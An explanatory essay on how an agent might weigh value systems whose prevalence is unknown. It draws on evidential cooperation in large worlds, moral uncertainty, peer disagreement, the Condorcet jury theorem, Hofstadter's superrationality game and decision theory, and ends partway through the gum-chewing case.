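# Giving weight to value systems when it is unknown how common they are

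## What does it mean to weigh value systems of unknown prevalence?

Agents differ in what they ultimately care about. One wants less suffering in the world, another wants knowledge or beauty, and many want most of all for their own community to flourish. An agent that is willing to compromise has to decide how much weight to give other agents' aims relative to its own, usually without knowing how many agents hold them. Philosophers and decision theorists have approached this problem through the study of moral uncertainty, where one person is unsure which moral view is right, and through more recent work on cooperation between agents who can never meet.

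*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes an agent who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and who finds that very little of it is left around her. She can keep reducing it, which raises her own utility, and that of everyone who shares her aim, by 1. Or she can create a society whose members live happily, make art and do science, which does nothing for her own aim but raises by 100 the utility of agents elsewhere in the universe who care about such things. Those agents are too far away to reward or punish her. Oesterheld still takes them seriously because of superrationality, the idea that her choice is evidence about what similar reasoners will choose, including reasoners who could help her.

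The choice is harder than the comparison of 100 with 1 makes it look, because she has never met anyone from those distant places. Half of their inhabitants might care about art and science, or only one in a million might. She also doesn't know how common her own concern for suffering is.

### Value systems, utility functions and weights

A value system is what an agent ultimately cares about, not what it wants only as a means to something else. If the agent's preferences are orderly enough, a utility function can represent them. The function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average.

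These numbers carry less information than they seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and who is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Two sets of numbers fit her equally well:

- Amsterdam 0, Bangkok 0.75, Cardiff 1. The lottery is worth 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75, the same as Bangkok.
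- Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 4, Cardiff 5. The lottery is worth 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 5 = 4, again the same as Bangkok.

The second line is the first multiplied by 4, plus 1. Multiplying by any positive number and adding any constant would leave her choices unchanged, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. A gain of 1 for one agent therefore can't be compared with a gain of 100 for another without a reason for putting them on the same scale. Oesterheld acknowledges this problem in his own example and assumes for the time being that the comparison makes sense.

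A weight is the factor by which a value system's utility is multiplied before the utilities are added. The result of the addition is a compromise utility function, which every party to the compromise agrees to maximize in place of its own:

u* = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Oesterheld justifies using a weighted sum with a version of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that all the parties, and the compromise itself, rank gambles by expected utility, and that whenever every party likes gamble P at least as much as gamble Q, the compromise ranks P at least as high as Q. Then the compromise is equivalent to a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions. The theorem does not determine the size of the weights, so an agent could give itself all the weight and everyone else none and still satisfy it.

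In the suffering reducer's case, let her own value system have a weight of 1 and the art-and-science value system a weight of w. Her first option then adds 1 to the compromise utility and her second adds 100 × w, so the second is better whenever w is above 0.01. Her ignorance about numbers matters only if it is a reason to push w below one in a hundred. (Doubling a weight has the same effect as doubling the unit of the utility it multiplies, so even this threshold presupposes a fixed scale.)

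The prevalence of a value system is the share of agents in a given population who hold it. The population has to be stated because the share can differ considerably between populations. Oesterheld argues that an agent gains only from helping others who reason superrationally, and he suspects that such reasoners are more open-minded and philosophically inclined than other agents. A value system could therefore be rare in the universe but common among the agents who matter for the compromise, or the reverse.

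Johannes Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, turns prevalence into a quantity that an agent can reason with. Each agent has a type, which covers both its values and its circumstances. An agent of type t assigns a probability, p(t′ | t), to any given other agent's being of type t′. If there are n agents and their contributions simply add up, the expected utility of an agent of type t is:

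what it achieves for itself + (n − 1) × the sum, over all types t′, of p(t′ | t) × what an agent of type t′ achieves for type t

When n is very large, the first term hardly matters, because nearly everything the agent can hope for comes from others. The agent multiplies the help it would expect from each type by how common it believes that type to be, so if it thinks one in a thousand others is of some type, it multiplies that type's help by a thousandth. This multiplier applies to what the agent expects to receive. Treutlein treats the further question of how much weight the agent should give that type in return as a bargaining problem.

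### Credence, prevalence and content

An agent can be ignorant about a value system in three ways, which are easy to confuse. It may not know whether the view is correct. Its degree of belief that the view is correct, between 0 and 1, is called a credence. It may not know how common the view is. Or it may not know what the view recommends in the case at hand.

Credence in a value system, meaning how likely one thinks it is to be true, is different from knowledge of how common it is or what it recommends. Oesterheld cites a survey in which 23.6% of the philosophers who responded called their values consequentialist, which means roughly that they judge acts by their results. A student who has read the survey knows how common the view is among those respondents. She also knows what it recommends in a simple case. If a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one,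 a consequentialist who counts lives will divert it. She may still have no idea whether consequentialism is true, and she can't work that out from the 23.6%.

A convinced utilitarian, by contrast, has no doubt that total welfare is all that matters, and she can say which of two policies is better if she knows what each would do to welfare. Her only uncertainty about utilitarianism is what share of the universe's intelligent species ever arrive at it.

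Someone can know that a value system is common without knowing what it requires. A convert to a religion, for example, may be unable to read the language of its scripture. She is certain that the scripture is right and knows that every adult in her village lives by it, but she does not know what it asks her to do. The values of distant agents present a similar problem on a larger scale. Respect for authority may be common throughout the universe, as Oesterheld observes, but different groups respect different authorities, so a stranger who knows only that the attitude is common has little idea how to serve it.

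A value system can have a high weight and still have little influence on the compromise if we don't know what it values. If an act is equally likely to produce a gain or a loss of 10 units for a value system, that system's expected contribution is zero, whatever its weight. People disagree about how precise our knowledge needs to be. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so that a mind that understood all of them except our dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. Oesterheld thinks this goes too far. A world of repetitive happiness would be dull, but still much better than a world full of suffering, so even a rough idea of what others value could be worth acting on. He adds that his own concern with suffering may influence this judgement.

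Writers most easily confuse credence with prevalence. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on combining utilitarianism with deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results), defines credences over ethical theories as numbers that sum to 1. It describes an outcome as "fanatical" when a theory with low credence, or one "advocated by very few in a society", has an outsized effect on the decision. These conditions are different, since someone who opposed slavery when almost everyone around her accepted it could have had high credence in her view while knowing how few people shared it. If many people reach a moral view independently, that may be some evidence for it, but inferring that a view is correct because it is popular requires an argument. If the numbers only represent how many people hold each theory, the calculation is closer to an election than to reasoning under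 uncertainty, because a rise in the birth rate among utilitarians would change the result even though nobody had learned anything about ethics.

### The standard rule for moral uncertainty

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or valuable, rather than about facts. In *Normative Uncertainty*, William MacAskill (2014) gives the example of having £20 to spend on either a good restaurant meal or four bednets that would protect eight children against malaria. He supposes that he knows everything relevant about what the money would do, but he still does not know whether buying the meal would be wrong, because he does not know how strong his obligations to distant strangers are.

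The standard rule for such cases is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend at book length in *Moral Uncertainty*. An act's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to a given moral theory. To apply the rule, an agent multiplies each act's choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory, adds up the products for each act, and picks the act with the highest total.

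The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a suitable case. An agent has a credence of 0.49 that the members of some animal species have moral standing, and she can do something that would benefit a human being very slightly while harming those animals massively. Let the benefit be 1 and the harm 100, both figures chosen for illustration:

| | The animals have no moral standing (credence 0.51) | The animals have moral standing (credence 0.49) | Expected choiceworthiness |
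|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 1 − 100 = −99 | 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × (−99) = −48 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She should refrain, although she thinks the act is slightly more likely than not to be right. Any credence above 0.01 that the animals have moral standing would be enough to rule the act out. The suffering reducer faced the same threshold, since in both cases a small multiplier is applied to a stake a hundred times larger than the opposing one. But the multiplier here is a credence that a view is correct, whereas the suffering reducer has no doubts about her own view and is deciding how much weight to give other people's.

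An alternative is to follow whichever theory one finds most credible, a rule known as My Favorite Theory. Under this rule, the agent in the table would act despite a 49% chance of doing something terrible. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that the rule also depends on how one counts theories. Under this rule, a person with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival view should follow utilitarianism. If she then notices that her utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, at 30% each, the rival becomes her favourite and she should do the opposite, even though both versions agree about the choice.

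Their positive argument is that we should treat moral doubt and factual doubt the same way. Suppose someone is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons in the relevant sense. She cannot tell whether she is missing facts about what chickens experience or moral knowledge about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat chicken. Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, among others, disagree, holding that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever she believes about them. The rule also requires precise credences and a common scale for the theories, and its defenders allow that an agent without precise credences would have to depart from it.

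### Where the question comes from

In the seventeenth century, theologians debated how to act when in doubt about moral principles. Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits defended more permissive rules. Modern discussion grew after Ted Lockhart published *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* in 2000. In this tradition, the weight given to a moral view comes from one person's credence in it, and the number of people who hold the view matters, if at all, only as evidence about whether it is true.

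Prevalence became a separate problem with Oesterheld's proposal, now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) and earlier multiverse-wide superrationality. Someone who is certain that only suffering matters gives art no weight when she maximizes expected choiceworthiness. Under ECL she may have to give it considerable weight, because agents who love art may be able to reduce suffering where she cannot. How much they can do for her depends partly on how many there are. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that humans can act on ECL and sketches a model in which an agent's decisions correlate much more with those of agents who share its values than with those of agents who do not. If he is right, there are fewer partners with different values and there is less to compromise about.

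In the last appendix to his paper, Oesterheld raises the objection from ignorance. According to this objection, anything we say about the values of extraterrestrials is speculative, and we will never be certain enough of how common any particular value system is, so in practice we should take only our own into account. He rejects it, mainly because we do not know how common our own values are either. An agent must still decide whether to include value systems of unknown prevalence in the compromise and, if it does, whether it may give its own values extra weight. It must also settle what could justify calling any particular way of combining them neutral.

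## Does the number of agents who hold a value system matter?

Suppose the suffering reducer learned that nine out of ten agents elsewhere care about art. She might take this as a sign that art is worth caring about. She might keep her view of art's worth but expect more of her potential partners to want it. She might think that so many agents ought to have a say in what happens, whether or not they are right. Or she might carry on as before, since nobody has given her an argument. She doesn't actually know the number, and how she should handle that uncertainty depends on which of these reactions is correct.

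If the number of agents who hold a value system is evidence of whether it is true, someone who doesn't know that number is like someone who hasn't seen a test result. Suppose she is 20% confident that art matters in itself. A survey showing that most agents agree would raise her confidence to 30%, one showing that most don't would lower it to 10%, and she thinks the two results are equally likely. Her 20% is already the average of 30% and 10%, so the lack of a survey gives her no reason to lower it.

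If the number of agents who hold a value system measures how much cooperation is at stake, someone weighing value systems needs to estimate each one's share of agents to use Treutlein's formula for expected help. When a share is equally likely to be one in ten or one in a thousand, the average is about one in twenty, and nearly all of that comes from the one-in-ten possibility.

Not knowing how many agents hold each value system is a bigger problem if the number matters because each agent is entitled to a say. Suppose 900 agents hold one view and 100 hold another. Giving the two views equal weight gives each of the 100 nine times as much say as each of the 900, and someone who doesn't know the numbers can't tell whether she is favouring some agents in this way. Neighbours can learn the numbers by voting, but agents who can never communicate can't.

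And if only arguments count, not knowing the numbers costs her nothing.

### Other people's opinions as evidence

The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that if his judgement conflicted with someone else's, and he had no more reason to suspect the other person of error than himself, the conflict reduced him to "a state of neutrality" (quoted in Kelly 2006). Philosophers now discuss this as the problem of peer disagreement. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) defines your peer on a question as someone you think is as likely to be mistaken as you are, if the two of you disagree about it. The paper defends the equal weight view, on which you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own.

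In Elga's main argument, you see Horse A win a race, while a friend you have always considered as good a judge as you sees Horse B win. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident in your own verdict whenever this happened. After a hundred disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about seventy, and you would be extremely confident that you were the better judge, without having checked a single result. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that an opinion deserves no extra weight for being yours, so if you have 99 peers, yours is one opinion in a hundred.

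In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) objects that the equal weight view throws away the evidence the two people were disagreeing about. If two people study the same evidence for a hypothesis and reach credences of 0.8 and 0.2, the view requires both to move to 0.5, even if the evidence supports 0.2 and the second person read it correctly. And if the evidence supports 0.3 but two careless readers arrive at 0.7 and 0.9, on this view they can split the difference and be reasonable in holding a credence of 0.8.

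On Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and the opinions other people have formed from it. He imagines a mathematician who correctly proves a conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues, each of whom independently judges it unsound. Even though her proof is correct, she should become less confident, because she knows she sometimes makes mistakes and their verdicts give her reason to suspect one. As more peers independently give their opinions, those opinions make up more of the total evidence, until the original arguments hardly count.

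So it can't be true in general that only arguments matter, although it can be nearly true when the arguments are very strong. Kelly borrows a case in which friends split a restaurant bill and one of them calculates a share of $450, which is more than the whole bill. His usual competence at arithmetic gives nobody a reason to take the figure seriously, but few arguments in ethics are as decisive as the argument against his figure.

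Enoch (2010), in *Not just a truthometer*, gives another argument against the equal weight view. He argues that we can't step outside our own point of view to assess how reliable people are, ourselves included. Lee, in *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide*, illustrates the argument with two friends who disagree about which chocolate went into a mousse. To judge how far to trust my friend Solomon about chocolate, I have to look at how often he gets it right, and I can only go by what seems right to me. If it seems to me that the mousse contains Guanaja and he denies it, I have gained some evidence that he is less reliable than I thought. Solomon can reason the same way about me, but Enoch denies that this restores the balance, because my reason for trusting him less is that the mousse contains Guanaja and he thinks it doesn't, not that we disagree.

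Lee replies that I know, from my own point of view, that I make mistakes about chocolate as often as Solomon does, and that he thinks I have made one now. A mistake by Solomon therefore explains our disagreement no better than a mistake by me. This seems right, and Enoch's argument becomes harder to accept as more people disagree, since someone whose answer to a sum differs from that of 99 peers would have to suppose that all 99 were mistaken. Machuca (2024) adds that in real disputes we rarely know enough about our own reliability, or our opponents', to settle the matter by trusting ourselves.

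The equal weight view affects moral disputes less than one might expect. Elga describes Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They also disagree about related questions, such as whether humans have souls and whether rights figure prominently in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of them. She therefore doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion and doesn't consider her a peer on that question. Elga argues that if Ann sets aside all these connected issues, too little of her outlook remains for her to have any definite opinion of Beth's moral judgement.

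This makes a value system's prevalence among distant agents in the universe nearly useless as evidence. The suffering reducer has the least reason to regard agents as peers when their values differ most from hers. Those she does regard as peers will mostly agree with her already, so counting their views does little to test her own.

### A hundred and one judges

Elga's claim that many peers should swamp one's own opinion relies on an effect usually credited to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. Suppose 101 judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 55% chance of being right. On average 55.55 of them will be right, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5. The majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer are right, which is roughly one standard deviation below the average and happens about 16% of the time. The majority is therefore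 right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 judges, it is right more than 99.9% of the time.

If 100 of the 101 copy the remaining one, the vote is always unanimous, and it is right 55% of the time. In an intermediate case, five teachers make up their own minds and everyone else follows one of them, in groups of about equal size. The majority is then right about 59% of the time, hardly better than asking one person.

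Even when judgements are perfectly independent, the strength of the evidence depends on how many votes one side leads by, not on its share of the vote. If each judge is right 55% of the time, each vote of the lead multiplies the odds in that side's favour by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. A lead of 6 to 4 takes someone who started out undecided to about 60% confidence. A lead of 600 to 400 makes her practically certain, although the share is the same. To use a value system's popularity as evidence, one would therefore have to know how many independent judgements lie behind it, as well as the percentage who hold it.

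Moral opinions are probably not independent. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all the Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation believed in an important distinction between analytic truths (true by meaning alone, such as that bachelors are unmarried) and synthetic ones, while most of those who had studied at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe that this was an accident. Someone who takes her belief from her teacher may well be reliable if the teacher is, but her belief adds no evidence beyond the teacher's. Kelly writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence." People pick up moral views from parents, priests and laws at least as much as philosophers pick up theirs from supervisors, so the opinions of several billion people might amount to a few dozen independent judgements, or fewer.

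Civilizations that have never been in contact would be more independent, since they can't have copied one another. If ten of them had each worked out that suffering is bad, that might be better evidence than the agreement of ten billion people on one planet. But Kelly also counts a shared source of belief as a failure of independence. Evolution may give social animals a special concern for their relatives wherever it operates, and then the ten civilizations would agree about family for a reason unrelated to whether they are right.

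### Is there anything to be right about?

Condorcet's result also assumes that there is a correct answer and that each judge is more likely than not to find it. If each of the 101 judges is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time, and one should favour the minority's answer. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, suggests that moral questions might be like this. If finding the true moral theory is like finding the true theory of physics, she writes, polling people would yield a "folk morality" as inaccurate as the folk physics they would give if polled about motion.

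Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. For them, these worries are about the quality of the evidence, and better or more independent judges would help. Antirealists deny that there are such truths, so they have a more basic objection to treating the number of people who hold a view as evidence for it. Robinson gives the example of two people planning a holiday, one of whom wants to ski and the other to snorkel. They don't disagree about any fact. If ten friends join them and eight want to ski, that is relevant to where they should all go, but it doesn't show that skiing is the correct preference. An antirealist may take the same view of a disagreement between someone who loves art and someone who cares only about suffering.

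Elga's argument is about factual claims, and he tells readers who don't regard the abortion question as factual to substitute a question that is. Peer disagreement therefore gives a thoroughgoing antirealist no reason to change her fundamental values, though it can give her reason to change her mind about what serves them.

Some positions fall in between. If what is right depends on a culture's practices, members of that culture can be mistaken about it, and other members' opinions are evidence. Or an antirealist may think that her real values are those she would endorse after long reflection. She doesn't yet know what those are, so she can learn something from people who resemble her and have reflected for longer. But the relevant population is then people with a similar psychology. The beliefs of most agents in the universe are very weak evidence of where her own reflection would lead.

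Someone unsure whether moral realism is true could lose something by betting that it is and treating the number of agents who hold a value system as evidence about the moral facts. The argument for this wager is that if there are no moral facts, nothing matters, so she loses nothing. Robinson rejects a similar argument, because what one does could still matter rationally even if it didn't matter morally. An agent who wants to reduce suffering would still want less of it in a universe without moral facts, and by her own standards she would have lost something if she had given that aim less weight to follow the majority.

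Oesterheld's argument for cooperation does not assume that moral facts exist, so moral realists and antirealists can both accept it. It relies on how other agents are likely to decide, whether or not their values are correct. Even a utilitarian who is certain of her view can gain from the cooperation of people she considers mistaken.

### What gets added up

Robinson distinguishes three ways to decide what an automated system should do when the people it affects disagree morally. A moral solution applies a moral theory or principle and largely ignores who believes what. A compromise solution feeds people's views into a procedure for finding a fair or acceptable outcome. An epistemic solution treats their views as evidence of what is morally true.

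*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes between the kinds of aggregation that such a system might have to do. Value aggregation combines the considerations that bear on an act, such as privacy and welfare, into one evaluation. Uncertainty aggregation works like maximizing expected choiceworthiness, but averages over possible states of the world as well as moral theories. Social aggregation combines the preferences or judgements of different people.

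The two classifications fit together, and they show what someone is committed to when she cares about numbers:

| What the number is for | Response to disagreement | Main kind of aggregation | If most holders copied their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of truth | Epistemic | Uncertainty | The number loses most of its force |
| Claims to a say | Compromise | Social | No change, since each holder still has a claim |
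| Gains from cooperation | Compromise | Social, averaged over guesses about who exists | No change, if the holders still reciprocate |
| Nothing | Moral | Value | No change |

The last column is a useful test. One of Robinson's examples is a seatbelt requirement, which some people think is morally required because it saves lives and others find repugnant because it restricts freedom. Suppose that 60 people out of 100 support the requirement and all 60 got the idea from the same television programme. As evidence, their opinions count for little more than the presenter's alone. In a vote they still win by 60 to 40, and few of us would think it fair to give them a single ballot. If someone would discount the 60 because they share a source, that person is looking for the truth about seatbelts; otherwise, they are probably trying to treat people fairly.

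Cooperation between distant agents fits the scheme imperfectly. Baum and Slavkovik formally define the social version as a function from people's rankings of the options to a collective choice. A ranking shows that the art lovers prefer the new society, but not that it is worth 100 to them against the suffering reducer's 1. Her case for compromise depends on that difference, so she needs utility functions on a common scale. She also has to average over the possibilities, as in uncertainty aggregation, but her probabilities are about which agents exist rather than who is right.

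Someone can also ignore how many people hold a view and still count the people a policy affects. A utilitarian who gives no weight to a view's popularity still cares whether a policy harms ten people or ten thousand, because what happens to them matters to her whatever they believe. This kind of counting belongs to value aggregation.

Baum and Slavkovik argue that aggregating everyone's preferences still requires moral choices, though some writers hope it will let them avoid taking a position in ethics when nobody can agree on the right theory. Somebody has to determine who counts as a stakeholder, how to represent each person's views, and which procedure to use. The question of who counts is especially hard for a compromise across the universe, and no vote can settle it, because somebody would first have to decide who may vote.

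Robinson sees the same regress. People who disagree about seatbelts may also disagree about whether to resolve the matter by voting or by weighing evidence, and then about how to resolve that, so any decision-maker has to start somewhere without agreement. She proposes starting wherever the moral risk is lowest, where moral risk combines the chance of getting things morally wrong with how much one would lose by it. She acknowledges that this doesn't favour voting or weighing evidence in general. It also isn't neutral between realists and antirealists, because moral risk exists only if there is something to get wrong. Robinson assumes that there is, but allows in a footnote that if there are no moral facts, compromise may be the only response that makes sense. An antirealist would need a reason other than moral risk to compromise with agents whose values she doesn't share.

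## Why would an agent serve values it does not share?

An agent might serve values she does not share because the people who hold them may do something for her in return. Suppose one donor wants a ban on fox hunting, another wants hunting to stay legal, and each is about to give £1,000 to a campaign on their own side. If the campaigns are equally effective, the two gifts cancel out. Both donors also care, though less strongly, about a children's hospital. Without changing their views on hunting, they can agree to give the money to the hospital instead. The hospital then gets £2,000, and the law on hunting is the same as if they had funded the campaigns.

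People with different moral views can agree to do something that each of them prefers by their own standards, which philosophers call moral trade. Their aims don't have to be directly opposed. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has strong reservations about humans colonizing space. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, he is willing to let others pursue it and hopes that in return they will consider safeguards against future suffering. He doesn't think the case for compromise depends on giving other people's aims any moral weight of their own.

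The terms of a compromise depend on what each side can do. If the donor who wants a ban has £3,000 and her opponent still has £1,000, she can match his gift to the hospital and spend her remaining £2,000 on the campaign, which leaves her as far ahead on hunting as before. Tomasik accepts that compromises give more to the powerful and sees no way to avoid this.

The donors also have to trust each other, since either could promise to fund the hospital and secretly give the money to the campaign instead. On Earth, contracts and reputations often solve this problem. The suffering reducer has neither, and she can't tell distant art lovers what she will do or find out what they did, so she needs some other reason to expect them to help her.

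### Twenty letters

Oesterheld finds a reason for an agent to serve values it does not share in a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Hofstadter sends 20 people the same letter, asking each to reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect) without talking to the others. Each C adds $2 to everyone else's winnings, and each D adds $5 to the sender's own. Every player cares only about her own bank balance. Hofstadter tells them in the letter that he chose them because they think alike about odd problems like this one.

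| | All 19 others cooperate | All 19 others defect |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $38 | $0 |
| You defect | $43 | $5 |

A player gets $5 more by defecting in both columns, and the same is true for any number of cooperators in between. If all 20 players reason this way, they get $5 each rather than the $38 each they would get by all cooperating.

Now suppose the other 19 players are exact copies of you in the same situation, and that everyone's thinking is deterministic. You have no influence on them, but they will do whatever you do. Since you can't act differently from them, you are choosing between $38 and $5. Hofstadter compares this to arithmetic. A pupil who divides 507 by 13 and gets 39 can expect every other competent pupil to get the same answer, although she had no effect on their work. A player who concludes that cooperating is rational can expect similar reasoners to conclude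 the same.

Cooperating can earn you more even if the other players aren't exact copies of you. Suppose you think each of them is 50% likely to cooperate if you do and 30% likely if you don't. Cooperating then earns you $38 × 0.5 = $19 on average, while defecting earns $38 × 0.3 + $5 = $16.40. Cooperating earns more whenever the two probabilities differ by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With a million players and the same payoffs, a difference of three in a million would be enough.

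A player called Dennis is unlikely to do better still by deciding that the rational policy is to cooperate unless your name is Dennis. Oesterheld points out that nobody else has a reason to give Dennis special treatment. If Dennis makes an exception for himself, this is evidence that a player called Dana is making an exception for Dana.

The argument also depends on the agent not knowing too much about what others will choose. In another of Oesterheld's versions, you are about to post your C when a postal worker, who has become very good at predicting these games, tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. You can now learn almost nothing more about their choices from your own, so you change your answer and take the $5. Then you realize that the postal worker has been telling everyone similar things, and that the others defected for the same reason you did.

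We usually know a fair amount about how people around us will behave, so Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few applications on Earth. We know next to nothing about the decisions of agents beyond the reach of our telescopes, so our own reasoning may be some of the best evidence we have about theirs. The suffering reducer's choice is valuable as evidence because she doesn't know what distant agents will decide, but she also doesn't know what they want, which makes it harder for her to help them.

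### What everyone gains if everyone helps

In a large universe, someone who cares mainly about art may face the reverse of the suffering reducer's problem. Her world already has nearly all the art it can use, and it is full of suffering that she could easily relieve, though doing so would not further her own aim. If the two think alike, each can treat their own decision as evidence about the other's.

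To work out how much the suffering reducer should care about everyone else's aims, Oesterheld considers an idealized case with n agents whose decisions are perfectly correlated. Each agent can produce either a benefit of b for her own values or a benefit of h for each of k agents picked at random from the n.

- If she serves her own values, everyone else serves their own too, and she gets b.
- If she helps, everyone helps. There are n helpers, and each has a k/n chance of picking her as one of the beneficiaries, so she can expect n × (k/n) × h = k × h.

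An agent should give up a benefit of b to provide k strangers with h each whenever k × h is greater than b. For example, she should give up a benefit of 1 to provide a single stranger with 1.1, or ten strangers with 0.2 each. Her own values get no priority, even though she started out caring only about them. This result depends on symmetry between the agents. Oesterheld assumes that everyone is equally easy to help, that one agent's gain is neither good nor bad for the others, and that all benefits are on a common scale. We need a separate argument to decide whether an agent may favour her own values when the parties are less alike.

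The result also changes if the correlation is weak. Suppose her decision to help raises the probability that each of the others helps by only one percentage point. In a large population she then gives up b and gains about 0.01 × k × h, so helping has to do a hundred times as much good as before to be worthwhile. Adding more agents doesn't change this, because there would be more helpers but each would be less likely to pick her.

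A single act can serve many agents at once if they share a value system and care about what happens far away, and this is when large numbers matter. For example, a thriving society in one galaxy serves every art lover who cares about art everywhere. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all, and that our cooperation makes each of the others only 1% more likely to cooperate. If there are a billion others, we can still expect ten million more of them to cooperate if we do.

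Another example has ten civilizations, each with its own world and a different value system, so all ten systems are equally common. Each civilization can pursue its own values, which scores 10 by those values and 1 by each of the other nine, or a compromise that scores 3 by all ten. Every civilization cares about distant worlds as much as its own, and scores add up across worlds.

| What the civilizations do | Total score by one civilization's values | Average per world |
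|---|---|---|
| All pursue their own values | 10 + 9 × 1 = 19 | 1.9 |
| All compromise | 10 × 3 = 30 | 3 |
| It alone compromises | 3 + 9 × 1 = 12 | 1.2 |
| It alone pursues its own values | 10 + 9 × 3 = 37 | 3.7 |

This has the same structure as the game with the letters. Everyone does better if all ten civilizations compromise than if none do, but each would do best by being the only one that doesn't. By its own values, a civilization that compromises loses 7 points on its own world, where the score falls from 10 to 3. It gains 2 points for each other civilization that compromises, because the score on that civilization's world rises from 1 to 3. If all nine others compromise, it gains 18 points. Compromising is therefore worthwhile if it raises each of the others' probability of compromising by more than 7/18, or about 39 percentage points.

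The civilizations in this example know that the ten value systems are equally common, and they already have a compromise that serves all ten equally. An agent who doesn't know how common each value system is can't be sure which compromise to adopt.

### Whose values count

This applies to the suffering reducer only if there are agents who reason enough like her that her decision is evidence about theirs, and who are in a similar situation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR is an older name for ECL) emphasizes that the usual argument assumes both, and that differences between the participants make it unclear whether they face the same decision. For example, it isn't obvious that a species with no art to spare faces the same decision as a species with nothing else to spare.

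Both sides have to care about what happens in places they will never see. Finnveden assumes in *Implications of ECL* that the agent cares about events outside our light cone, the region that light-speed signals can connect with us. A parent who wants children everywhere to be happy can take part, but one who cares only about her own children's happiness has nothing to gain from cooperators elsewhere.

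The suffering reducer must also have some idea of what the others value and be able to provide it. If a distant alien wants to eat ice cream, for example, she can't give it any. Some impersonal aims are also hard to serve. An agent may want a certain theorem to be proved somewhere in the universe but not care about further proofs, so the suffering reducer would have to know whether anyone else had already proved it. Aims that add up across places, such as reducing total suffering, are much easier to serve without coordination.

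By Oesterheld's reasoning, an agent has no superrational reason to benefit others whose decisions are uncorrelated with hers, even if they meet all the other conditions. Suppose you were playing Hofstadter's game against 19 people who you know make fun of superrationality whenever they can. They would reject your reason for cooperating, so your cooperation would be no evidence of what they will do.

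It isn't a problem if some agents benefit without cooperating. Too many freeloaders can ruin an ordinary trade arrangement, but the expected return from ECL depends on how many agents cooperate because they reason similarly, regardless of how many others take advantage. The agents the suffering reducer helps don't need to be able to help her in return, either. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. If all three think alike, A has a reason to help B, because helping B is evidence that C will help her.

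This is a strange way to decide whose interests matter. Most of us think a starving child's claim to food doesn't depend on whether she has thought about decision theory. But in a superrational compromise, the child and an animal in pain count only because some of the cooperators, such as the suffering reducer, care about them. A cruel value system would get some weight if its holders reasoned as the suffering reducer does, although serving it would probably be so bad by the standards of the other value systems that the compromise would rarely include it.

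Under ordinary morality, people should also help when they get nothing out of it. The suffering reducer, however, makes art because she expects this to go along with less suffering elsewhere, and she would have no reason to continue if she stopped expecting that.

### Counting only what an act causes

Many philosophers would reject the first step of her reasoning. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what her act would cause. The suffering reducer's act has no effect in distant galaxies, so she only loses by making art. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only box B, and is empty if the predictor expected you to take both. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, since their choice can't change what is already inside. In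 a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

Their best argument is that acts can be evidence of things that it would be foolish to act on. Suppose 90% of people who chew gum die young of throat abscesses, compared with 10% of those who don't. Researchers then discover a gene that gives people abscesses and also leads them to chew gum, and find that the gum itself is protective:

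| | Has the gene | Lacks the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Doesn't chew | 99% die | 11% die |

Chewing gum is clearly the right choice. But chewing is a sign of having the gene, so an agent who treats her choices as evidence would apparently have to abstain.

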